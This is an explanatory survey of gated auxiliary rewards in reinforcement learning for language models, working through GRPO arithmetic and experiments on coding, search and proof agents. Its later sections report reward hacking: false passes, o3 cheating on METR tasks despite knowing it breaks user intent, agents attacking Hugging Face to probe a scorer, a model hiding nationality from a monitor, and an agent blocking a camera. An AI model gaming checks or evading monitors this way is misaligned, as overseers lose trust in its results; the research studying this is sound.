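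A small λ gives less protection under GRPO. If every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only in their auxiliary part, and GRPO's rescaling magnifies even a tiny difference. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CONCUR* using GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardizes each kind of reward separately before adding them. In a group of eight correct responses, one has an auxiliary score 0.01 below the others and gets a total of −2.47. This is a larger penalty than the −1.87 that each wrong response gets in a group with four perfect responses and four wrong ones. Groups in which every response is correct become more common as the model improves, so this pressure is strongest on the tasks it has nearly mastered.

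Leng and colleagues also measured how the gated rewards affected performance. They trained three language models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing, with every reward at weight 1 and a length reward inside each gate. Responses to writing tasks could also earn a gated score from a reward model. Setting all gated rewards to zero raised the average mathematics score by more than seven points on every model, and lowered the writing score by more than four. Halving their weights improved mathematics far less than removing them did, as one would expect if rescaling undoes much of the reduction.

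But rescaling doesn't fully explain the loss in mathematics, because scores stayed more than six points below those from training without the gated rewards even with plain GRPO and no division by the standard deviation. With λ = 1, the bound allows the optimal policy to lose up to half of the achievable success, and the loss in mathematics is well within that limit.

The proposed remedy is to give all fully successful responses in a group the same auxiliary score, the average of those responses' auxiliary scores. Mathematics scores rose by at least 6.3 points over GDPO, and writing scores also rose. However, for a task with a binary check and one auxiliary reward, the auxiliary reward no longer distinguishes between correct responses, so it wouldn't help a trainer who wants shorter correct proofs. The experiments cover only one mixture of tasks, and all but one of the gated rewards were for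 length.

### Postponing success to collect more credits

The bounds assume that A stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the trainer instead adds up 0.02 for every step and gives the total as reward if the attempt succeeds. There is no discounting, and the limit is 200 steps.

| What the agent does | Additive sum | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes at step 20 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Keeps busy and finishes at step 200 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
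| Keeps busy and never finishes | 4.0 | 0 |

The gate removes the reward for never finishing, but the agent still earns the most by delaying for 180 steps and finishing at the last moment. Because successes can now earn up to 5.0, the bound guarantees only a fifth of p*.

Dawdling can also make the agent succeed less often. Suppose every step carries a 1 percent risk of ruining the task. An agent that finishes at step 20 succeeds 82 percent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.82 × 1.4 = 1.15. If it waits until step 50, it succeeds only 61 percent of the time but earns an average of 0.605 × 2.0 = 1.21, the highest it can reach. The credits for looking busy therefore reduce its successes by about a quarter, even though a failed attempt never earns any credits.

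Sun and colleagues add up credits in this way, giving 0.1 for each correctly formatted turn. Formatting can earn at most 1.5 points over the 15 turns allowed, which is little compared with the 10 for a working patch. But in their main experiments, the gate also opens for patches that change the code and fail the tests. If four such patches are submitted, three after 5 turns and one after 15, with every turn correctly formatted, their combined outcome and formatting rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The 15-turn attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73.

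There are several ways to stop this:

- **Pay once.** A trainer can pay for each milestone only the first time the agent reaches it.
- **Cap the total.** With a cap of 0.2, the agent has no reason to continue after step 10. The guarantee rises to 1/1.2, or 83 percent of p*.
- **Pay the average.** If A is the share of steps that were well formed, a clean attempt earns the same at step 20 as at step 200. An agent that has made mistakes can still dilute them, however. With 5 bad steps out of 20, its share is 75 percent, and 180 more good steps raise it to 97.5 percent.

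A cost per step larger than the credit also works, as does potential-based shaping, which deducts reward when the agent loses ground.

Accumulated credits also affect how much risk the agent takes. Suppose success earns a base reward of 1, and the agent can finish the task by a safe route with a 90 percent chance of success or a riskier route with an 80 percent chance. The riskier route adds 0.2 to the reward if it succeeds. With no accumulated credits, the riskier route has the higher expected reward (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 against 0.90). With 2.0 points of accumulated credits, the safe route does (0.9 × 3.0 = 2.70 against 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56), because the agent would lose all those credits if it failed.

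The best action therefore depends on the history of the attempt as well as the current situation. Planning researchers have the same problem with GUBS. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* describes its optimal policies as non-Markovian for this reason. Freire and Delgado deal with this by adding the accumulated cost to the state. A language model can usually take the history into account because it has the whole attempt in its context. A robot that receives only its current sensor readings would also need a running total of its credits.

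### How large a gated penalty can be

Inside a hard gate, penalties must total less than 1, because otherwise a success earns less than a failure.

*Lucy* (2025), on a small model that searches the web from a phone, has a formula that crosses this line. With r for correctness and b for a score of the model's behaviour, the reward is

R = r × log(1.001 + r × b)

If the response's XML tags are invalid, b is fixed at −0.5. Assuming that a correct answer has r = 1, a correct answer with invalid tags earns log(0.501) = −0.69, while a wrong answer with invalid tags earns 0. If a correct answer with valid tags has b = 1, it earns 0.69, so a model that gets the tags right less than half the time earns more on average by answering wrongly. Success by itself earns almost nothing, since a correct answer with valid tags and b = 0 earns only 0.001.

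The limit for Verma's soft gate takes slightly more work. With F for the F1 score and A for the bonus minus the penalties, his formula factors into

R = F × (1 + σ(F) × A)

An answer with F above 0 earns a positive reward as long as A is greater than −1/σ(F). Because σ(F) rises with F, this limit rises too, from close to −2 for an almost entirely wrong answer to −1.37 for a perfect one, where σ(1) = 0.731. If the penalties exceed the bonus by between 1.37 and 2, a perfect answer earns a negative reward, while a poor enough one still earns a positive reward.

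A positive reward isn't quite enough, because a better answer should also earn more than a worse one with the same behaviour. The reward rises with F as long as its derivative is positive:

1 + A × [σ(F) + F × σ(F) × (1 − σ(F))] > 0

The expression in square brackets is largest at F = 1, where it equals 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928, so A must stay above −1/0.928 = −1.08. At A = −1.2, a perfect answer earns 0.123, less than the 0.127 for a half-right one. If each unnecessary search lowered A by 0.1 and the agent had no bonus to offset the penalties, the eleventh search would push A below the limit and the fourteenth would make the reward for a perfect answer negative.

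A trainer can keep the penalties below the limit by capping their total. The floor in *RLPF* has a similar effect because it gives a correct program a minimum reward, no matter how slow the program is. But once the reward reaches the floor, behaving worse doesn't reduce it any further.

### Giving up early

A cost per step outside the gate can make an agent that rarely succeeds quit at once, as in the booking example, where 30 actions at 0.01 each cost 0.30. A penalty D for failing, whether the agent quits or tries, makes trying more attractive. Quitting at once then earns −D, and trying earns p − (1 − p)D − 0.30 on average. Trying is better if

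p × (1 + D) > 0.30

If the agent succeeds 5 percent of the time, D must exceed 5. If the success rate is 0.5 percent, D must exceed 59. Freire and Delgado prove more generally that, for any fixed penalty for quitting, there is some problem in which a policy with a lower success rate scores better. They prove the same for any fixed discount factor applied to costs.

Putting the action penalty inside the gate removes this incentive. The reward becomes S × (1 − 0.01n), where n is the number of actions. With a limit of 30 actions, a success earns at least 0.70 and a failure earns 0, so any chance of success makes trying worthwhile, and the optimal policy's success rate is at least 70 percent of p*. The size limit on penalties still applies, so the penalty per action has to stay below 1 divided by the maximum number of actions. If the agent could take 200 actions at the current penalty, a slow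 success would earn as little as −1, which is less than a failure.

The drawback is that failed attempts now carry no penalty, so an agent with no chance of success has no reason to stop before the limit. If actions use a lot of resources, the trainer may want it to quit. Some of the penalty for taking actions then has to apply even when the task fails, and the trainer has to decide how low the chance of success must be before the agent should give up.

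## What experiments show about gating and reward hacking

Researchers can test a gate by training the same model twice on the same task, once with gated auxiliary rewards and once with the same rewards added to the reward for success. Several groups have done this with small language models since 2025. Without the gate, the models tended to collect the auxiliary rewards and neglect the task. It is much less clear whether the gate also makes a model better at the task.

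### An agent that learned to submit

The largest effect is in Sun and colleagues' experiments on the programming agent from the earlier sections, which repairs bugs and has to call a Submit tool to hand in its patch. The agent is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open three-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate about 3,000 attempts by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and then trained it for 100 steps with GRPO. The table gives its results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from software projects, averaged over three random seeds.

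| Training | Submits something (%) | Submits a change to the code (%) | Fixes the bug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Rewards added, step 25 | 19.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Rewards added, step 100 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Rewards gated, step 25 | 67.0 | 23.8 | 0.2 |
| Rewards gated, step 75 | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 |
| Rewards gated, step 100 | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |

Without the gate, the agent almost stopped submitting, but its total reward kept rising. It often kept running the text-search command grep until it had used up its 15 turns. In one attempt, it spent turn after turn looking for a file whose location was already in the bug report.

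The reward values explain why this was worthwhile. A shell command earns 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for running without an error and 0.2 for the choice of tool, or 0.4 in total. An agent that uses all fifteen turns on commands and never submits therefore gets 6.0 minus a penalty of 2, or 4.0. If it instead submits after n turns and the patch fails the tests, it gets 0.4n, which is less than 4.0 when n is below 10. The agent did not find the best way to exploit the reward, since it could have earned more by searching for 14 turns and submitting on the fifteenth.

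With the gate, an attempt that runs out of turns receives only the −2 penalty, which is worse than the reward for an empty patch, so submitting is now always better than not submitting. By step 75, the agent submitted something in 93.8 percent of its attempts.

Most of these submissions were empty. At step 75, 71.4 percent of all attempts ended with a submission that changed nothing, compared with 28.0 percent before reinforcement learning. Empty submissions account for 43.4 points of the 46.2-point rise in completion. On a second test set of 50 Linux kernel crashes, the share of attempts that submitted a code change did rise, from 12 to 42 percent, but the agent fixed none of the crashes. On SWE-bench Verified, it fixed one bug in 500 (0.2 percent), the same as before.

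The agent had learned to submit, but it hadn't become better at repairing software. The model may have been too small for the task, since DeepSeek-V3 fixed 16.4 percent of the bugs with the same tools. Longer training didn't help. At step 100, the agent submitted less often than at step 75, and it changed the code less often than before reinforcement learning.

### Four settings of the gate

The main experiments provide little evidence about a gate that opens only on success, because the agent almost never fixed a bug. Sun and colleagues also tried four gate values, the strictest of which opens only on success. Their printed formula and their description differ on whether the gate opens when the outcome reward equals the gate value. The table shows what each version implies.

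| Gate value | When auxiliary rewards count, as described | When they count under the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Always | The agent submits something |
| −1 | The agent submits something | The agent changes the code and submits |
| 0 (main experiments) | The agent changes the code and submits | The patch passes the tests |
| 10 | The patch passes the tests | Never |

The results fit the description better than the printed formula. At a gate value of −2, the rates of submissions and code changes both fell to zero after 75 steps, as one would expect if an agent could keep its auxiliary rewards without submitting. Under the printed formula, an agent that never submitted would have earned only the −2 penalty, so agents would have had no reason to stop submitting.

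At a gate value of 10, both rates improved, though more slowly than at −1. Since hardly any patch passed the tests, the agent was learning almost entirely from the outcome rewards of −2, −1 and 0. The auxiliary rewards therefore weren't necessary for learning to submit, but they did speed it up, which is Sun and colleagues' argument for opening the gate before full success. With a threshold as low as −1, however, the agent will learn whatever is enough to pass it, which in this case was submitting a patch that changes something.

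### A search agent whose score rose as its answers got worse

Verma describes a similar failure in his search agent, a four-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Its first reward used the bonus and penalties from the soft-gated formula described earlier, but added them to the F1 score without a gate.

Training seemed to be going well around step 500, when the agent's average exact match, the percentage of its answers that match the reference exactly, was about 26.8 percent on questions held out from training. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its score for supported answers to about 88 percent, but exact match had fallen to 19.9 percent. At step 1,302, the responses grew so long that they reached the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit is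 an unlikely cause, although this doesn't prove that the additive reward was to blame.

Verma's timeline shows the agent making about one search per question at step 1,000, although he says it learned to search a lot because activity earned reward. One search makes more sense as an exploit than many, because this reward penalized extra searches and an agent could collect the bonus for support from a single retrieved passage.

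Verma then switched to the soft gate and reports that the hacking stopped. He also completed four comparison runs, each with one change to the gated design. One removed Clip-Cov, a technique for keeping some randomness in the model's choices during training.

| Change to the gated design | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reward for F1 alone | Training collapsed, with many needless searches, and Verma stopped it around step 600 |
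| Auxiliary rewards added without a gate | Training survived, but results were worse or declined |
| A constant in place of the gate | The worst results of the four |
| No Clip-Cov | Training survived, but progress was erratic and questions needing several searches suffered |

The ungated run in this table did not collapse as the earlier one did, possibly because it kept Clip-Cov, which the earlier run lacked. If so, Clip-Cov prevented collapse, and the gate only improved the results. Verma similarly concludes from the four runs that gating improves the quality of training but is not needed to prevent collapse.

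The run with a constant also fits poorly with Verma's argument that changing the weights only moves the exploit somewhere else. Multiplying the auxiliary rewards by the same number in every attempt produces an additive sum with different weights. If the run did this, two additive rewards gave noticeably different results, so the weights mattered.

Search agents do not always need auxiliary rewards, even though the run trained on F1 alone collapsed. Verma's explanation for the collapse is that a single reward eventually stops distinguishing between attempts, while several different rewards are unlikely to do so all at once. But Search-R1, an earlier search agent, was trained with a reward for correct answers only. Its three-billion-parameter version averages 33.9 percent on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 28.2 percent for Verma's agent. The comparison is not like for like,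 because Search-R1 trained on about eight times as many attempts per step.

The accuracy figures for the gated agent are also uncertain. Verma evaluated his best version twice, each time on 500 questions per benchmark, and got 30.8 percent in one and 23.1 percent in the other. He hasn't established why, but suggests that the test files, tool description, answer scoring or saved model may have differed. The 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in exact match that he attributes to reward hacking. That fall may still be real if he measured both of its figures in the same way, but figures from different evaluations can't be reliably compared. His best version scored higher than its predecessors in both evaluations.

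### Searching too much and too little

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to judge other models' answers. The judge reads two long responses to a question, can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and picks the better response. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct choice and up to 0.5 more for using suitable search tools, but only if the choice is correct. The researchers then varied the reward.

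When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, the judge searched excessively, both in training and in later tests. When they removed the reward for tool use altogether, the judge wrote shorter responses, avoided searching and guessed from what it already knew, and its performance dropped noticeably. They do not report accuracy for either variant, so readers cannot tell whether the extra searches made the judgments worse or only wasted computing time.

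Rewarding only correct answers therefore led to too little searching in this experiment and too much in Verma's, probably because the tasks differ. A judge choosing between two options is right half the time by guessing, so it can earn a fair amount of reward without searching. Verma's agent had to produce a name or a date, which it had little chance of guessing, and its reward depended only on F1, so there was no penalty for extra searches.

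Hu and colleagues also doubled the weight of the gated tool reward, from 0.5 to 1. The bound in the previous section allows the optimal policy at the higher weight to lose up to half of the achievable success. Average accuracy was 86.9 percent at the lower weight and 89.6 percent at the higher one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Using the right search tool usually helps the judge choose correctly, so the two rewards rarely conflict.

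### Wrong proofs with good ratings

Tu and colleagues tested the gate on mathematical proofs. A judge decides whether each proof is correct and rates its reasoning from 1 to 5. The researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 problems, giving it hints from human-written solutions, and tested it on 46 others without hints.

| Reward for the rating | Accuracy (%) | Wrong proofs rated 3 or higher (%) |
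|---|---|---|
| Added without a gate | 39.1 | 34.2 |
| Soft gate | 41.3 | 18.7 |
| Hard gate | 45.7 | 0.0 |

The results favour the hard gate, but only by three problems out of 46, or 6.5 percentage points. Separate training runs with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. The numbers chosen for the reward formula affect accuracy about as much as the gate does. Tu and colleagues kept the hard gate and tried nine combinations of the base reward for a correct answer and the rating that earns the full bonus. Accuracy ranged from 45.7 percent down to 39.4 percent, which is barely better than training without a gate.

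The judge's instructions don't allow a rating above 3, the middle of the scale, for a wrong proof. In the last column of the table, "rated 3 or higher" therefore means that about a third of the wrong proofs got the highest rating the instructions allow.

The zero for the hard gate can't describe the judge's ratings of the test proofs either. If no wrong proof had a rating of 3, the best possible average would come from giving 5 to every correct proof and 2 to every wrong one. With 45.7 percent correct, that average is

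0.457 × 5 + 0.543 × 2 = 3.37

Tu and colleagues report an average of 3.89. The zero probably means that no wrong proof earned any reward for its rating, which a hard gate guarantees by definition. It isn't evidence that the model stopped writing plausible but invalid proofs.

There is still good reason to expect the gate to help in this experiment, which used groups of only two attempts. If a correct proof earns 0.6 plus a bonus for its rating, and a wrong one can earn only the bonus, the correct proof always earns more, with or without the gate. The gate matters when both proofs are wrong. If their ratings are 3 and 2, they earn 0.3 and 0.2 without the gate, and GRPO's rescaling turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a correct proof and a wrong one. With the hard gate, both earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair.

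### When a learned model scores the steps

A process reward model is a separate model that rates each step of a piece of reasoning. It can tell a good failed attempt from a poor one, but it makes mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured the effects of replacing the check of the final answer with these ratings, and of using a gate to limit their use.

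If a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, their algorithm uses only the answer check. If every answer in the group is wrong, it uses the step ratings to compare the attempts, whereas a hard gate would give no reward. In both designs, a failed attempt with high step ratings can never earn more than a success in the same group.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. One method multiplied the step ratings into a single score for the whole response, and the other credited each step according to its own rating and those of later steps. The averages below give each benchmark equal weight.

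| Reward | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| One score per response, no gate | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| One score per response, gated | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| Credit for each step, no gate | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| Credit for each step, gated | 41.6 | 27.8 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a gate can protect accuracy. Training on one ungated score per response did far worse than training on the answer check alone, and adding the gate reversed the loss. Crediting individual steps without a gate did less harm but still lowered the average by three points compared with the answer check.

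The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost much less accuracy with ungated scoring. It averaged 42.0 percent with the answer check alone, 40.9 percent with one ungated score per response, and 43.6 percent with gated credit for each step. Agrawal and colleagues report that their method improved average accuracy by about 20 percent for the smaller model and 12 percent for the larger one. They average the percentage gains across benchmarks, so a benchmark with a low starting score has a large influence. Average accuracy itself rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

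The researchers also scored the trained models' answers with a second process reward model, which was not used in training, to check whether the models had learned to exploit the first. They did this on problems that the trained models almost never solved.

| Training | Score from the model used in training | Score from the independent model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response, no gate | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
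| Credit for each step, gated | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6 |

After ungated training, the answers got high ratings from the process reward model used in training, but from almost no other rater. They were long and divided into clear steps, but contained basic errors. After gated training, the independent model rated the answers more highly, which suggests that the reasoning had improved in ways that weren't specific to one set of ratings. But both trained models got fewer than 2 percent of these problems right. As in the bug-fixing experiment, gating prevented reward hacking but didn't enable the model to solve hard problems.

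In January 2025, DeepSeek researchers reported training R1-Zero, a reasoning model, with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format of the response. They didn't use learned reward models because these can lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra computing power and complicates the process. The researchers had also tried process reward models, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge automatically whether a step is correct.

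DeepSeek's format reward had no gate, but a response could earn it only once, so a model couldn't accumulate it by making an attempt longer. Although DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for R1-Zero, it used them in a later stage of training for the model's successor, R1, to make answers helpful and harmless, because those qualities can't be checked against an answer key.

### What the comparisons support

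The experiments suggest that a gate matters most when success is rare and auxiliary rewards are easy to earn. Sun and colleagues' agent fixed one bug in 500 but could earn 6 points by running commands, and without the gate it almost stopped submitting. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, replacing the answer check with step ratings lowered the weaker model's score by 15 points and the stronger one's by about 1. The bounds in the previous section are consistent with this pattern.

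The agents in these comparisons were small, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were short. The gate might matter less for a more capable model, because such a model succeeds more often, or it might matter more, because the model is better at finding exploits. Finding out would require comparisons on larger models.

Results from complete systems are weak evidence about the effect of gating. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries. A query that returns the right result earns 1, minus a penalty of up to 0.5 if the response is long, and a wrong query earns 0 whatever its length. The model gets 65.3 percent of the questions right on a standard benchmark, beating two competing systems that write two to three times as much text. A model trained with a gated length penalty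 can therefore perform well. But the competitors also differ in their base models and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the gate contributed.

Results are more mixed on whether gated auxiliary rewards are better than none. The auxiliary rewards helped Hu and colleagues' judge, which stopped searching for evidence without them, and helped the programming agent learn to submit sooner. But in Leng and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, gated rewards, mostly for length, lowered mathematics scores. A trainer therefore needs some reason to think that the rewarded behaviour leads to success, and should include a run without the auxiliary rewards to check whether they help.

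## What the gate cannot prevent

A hard gate makes every reward depend on the success check. An attempt that passes the check without doing the task, called a *false pass*, earns the full reward for success, plus any auxiliary rewards inside the gate. The bounds derived earlier guarantee only a rate of passing, and that rate includes false passes.

### How false passes take over

Suppose an agent attempting a hard programming task has a 1 percent chance of an honest success and a 1 percent chance of a false pass. A finish-only reward is the same for both, so on average half of the reinforcement goes to false passes.

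With GRPO and groups of eight attempts, 85 percent of groups contain no pass and teach the agent nothing. Of the groups that do contain a pass, 93 percent contain exactly one. The mean reward in such a group is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8) = √7/8, so the advantage of the pass is

(1 − 1/8) / (√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

Each failure gets an advantage of −0.38. In half of these groups the only pass is false, so the algorithm has no genuine success to compare it with. The advantage of a lone pass grows with group size, reaching 7.9 in a group of 64. Trainers want a rare success to have a large effect on the agent, but a rare false pass has the same effect.

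The even split understates the problem if the agent is choosing between two approaches. Suppose that in 100 attempts the agent tries to solve the task 99 times and succeeds once. In the remaining attempt it tries an exploit, which works. The mean reward is 0.02, so without GRPO's rescaling each pass has an advantage of 0.98 and each failure −0.02. The advantages for each approach add up to

exploit: 0.98

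honest work: 0.98 − 98 × 0.02 = −0.98

Both approaches produced one pass, but the update makes the agent more likely to choose the exploit and less likely to try the task honestly. The steps that led to the honest success still get their 0.98, so the agent may also get better at the task, though it would have to improve quickly. If its honest work hasn't improved by the time it uses the exploit in 10 percent of its attempts, 92 percent of its passes will be false. Its pass rate will have risen from 2 percent to almost 11, which looks like progress on the training curve.

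The earlier bound for the hard gate can take this into account. Let h\* be the highest achievable rate of honest success, and φ the highest rate at which any policy can get false passes. The optimal policy passes the check at least h\*/(1 + λ) of the time, and false passes can make up at most φ of that. Its rate of honest success h therefore satisfies

h ≥ h\*/(1 + λ) − φ

If h\* is 0.05 and λ is 0.1, the guarantee no longer holds once φ reaches 0.045. The gate allows a larger λ than the additive sum does, but the check has to keep false passes well below the rate of honest success. Here φ is the rate at which an agent could pass falsely after training, which may be far higher than the rate at the start. If an exploit works every time, φ is 1, however rarely an untrained agent would find it.

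### Paying for each test passed

A graded reward might seem safer, because partly correct programs would also earn something and a false pass would have less of an advantage. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a loophole that let a program bypass the real tests. One reward gave 3 points for passing every test and nothing otherwise. The other gave points in proportion to the share of tests passed, so a program that passed 60 percent earned 1.8. Both added half a point for code that compiled.

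Hacking became common slightly later with the pro-rata reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hacking ended at about the same level. The model discovered its first hack no later, so the small delay came after that discovery. Wong and colleagues attribute the delay to the smaller advantages that the early hacks received.

An example with groups of 16, the size they used, shows why these advantages were smaller. If one attempt bypasses the tests and the other 15 fail, the all-or-nothing reward gives the hack an advantage of √15 = 3.87. Now suppose five of the 15 failures pass no tests, five pass 30 percent and five pass 60 percent. The pro-rata reward raises the group's average and spreads out the scores, so the hack's advantage falls to 2.25. It is still by far the highest in the group, because a program that bypasses the tests gets full marks under either reward.

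### Capable models and final checks

More capable models also exploit final checks, including some that their designers had tried to make robust. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on two sets of software and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on the first set and about 30 percent on the second. On one task it cheated in every run. In the second set, o3 could read the scoring code, which probably made the code easier to exploit. But these tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so access to the code may not explain the whole difference.

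In these evaluations, o3 received no reward for its scores. But METR takes the cheating as evidence of what training had reinforced, because the evaluations probably resembled the tasks used in training.

Modern language models often understand what their designers want, unlike the agent in CoastRunners, which had no way of knowing that it was supposed to finish the race. After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Asking it beforehand not to cheat made little difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives a cheating rate of 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the difference is three runs and could easily be due to chance.

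A year later, false passes were common enough to make one of METR's main measurements unusable. That measurement, a model's *time horizon*, is the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

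| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The last row applies when a trainer's check misses the cheating, because the algorithm treats every false pass as a success.

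If a training task can't be done honestly, any pass is false, and all of the positive reinforcement goes to cheating. Such tasks can be set by mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents involved had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scorer worked.

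Reward hacking may also affect behaviour outside the task. Wong and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, in which models that learned to exploit their training tasks also began to misbehave more widely, including deception and attempted sabotage. The researchers had primed the models to find exploits, so the study is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

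### Real successes reached in the wrong way

A check with no false passes would still leave a second problem, because the reward depends on the result and very different plans can produce the same result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that is trained to make a profit using a computer and discovers that it can send phishing emails and hold the victims' files to ransom. The ransom money is in the account, so a check of the balance correctly shows a profit.

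GRPO's basic update then reinforces the steps in which the agent wrote the emails, along with all the others. A trainer who anticipates phishing can penalize it, but plans that nobody has thought of are harder to rule out, and an agent that searches widely for ways to pass is likely to find some of them.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish hacks that need only one bad action from *multi-step reward hacking*, which needs at least two actions, none of them enough alone. Multi-step hacks are harder to detect because the early steps can look harmless. The early steps can also interfere with how the trainer evaluates the later ones.

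### The case for supervising the process

An alternative is to judge the steps and ignore the result. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this in *The spectrum* (2022), written for Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning. They contrast outcome-based systems, which are trained as a whole to improve the final result, with process-based systems, in which a task is split into steps that people understand and each step is supervised directly.

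People already rely on process when they can't test the result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before they had seen it working, because they understood its parts and deployment plan well. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can trust their conclusion if they reached it by finding relevant trials, discarding the badly designed ones and combining the rest.

One argument for training AI systems without outcome measures is that some tasks have no usable success check. A trainer can't wait thirty years to find out whether a forecast was right, and a gate can't help when nobody can compute S. The other is that such training gives no reward for gaming outcome measures. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this to matter more as systems improve, because at some point interfering with the measurement becomes easier than doing the task.

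Stuhlmüller and Byun also conceded that training the whole system for the result can almost always do better on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones and performed much better. A developer competing on a benchmark score therefore always has a reason to go back to rewarding results. Stuhlmüller and Byun did not claim to know which approach would win.

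### Rewarding each step for how good it looks now

Rating the steps is not enough if the agent still learns from the total. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it then looks for a process that gets good ratings and also leads to a high reward at the end, and a multi-step hack can do both. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore change what each action gets credit for. An ordinary agent chooses an action to maximize

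reward now + expected later rewards

Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + approval

To set the approval, the overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can recognize in advance.

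In the first of three experiments, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. This rating had a weight of 0.1, and the program earned up to 1 for the share of tests it passed.

Suppose the model could write either thorough tests, of which its program would pass 60 percent, or trivial ones, of which it would pass all. Both sets are correct and get the full rating. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with everything that follows:

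thorough tests: 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7

trivial tests: 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1

MONA credits that step with 0.1 in either case, so the model gains nothing by writing easier tests. In the experiment, the model with ordinary training learned to write simple tests and scored well on them, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both conditions used the same reward function and differed only in how training assigned credit.

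In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its score.

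The researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training, so the monitor may not be why it concealed nationality. In one experiment, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hinted instead.

The third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. The attempt was supposed to end when the camera recorded a box going in, but an agent could block the camera with a box and then push in both. The second box earned an extra point, so blocking the camera increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended, while agents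 that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it did the task without hacking at some settings.

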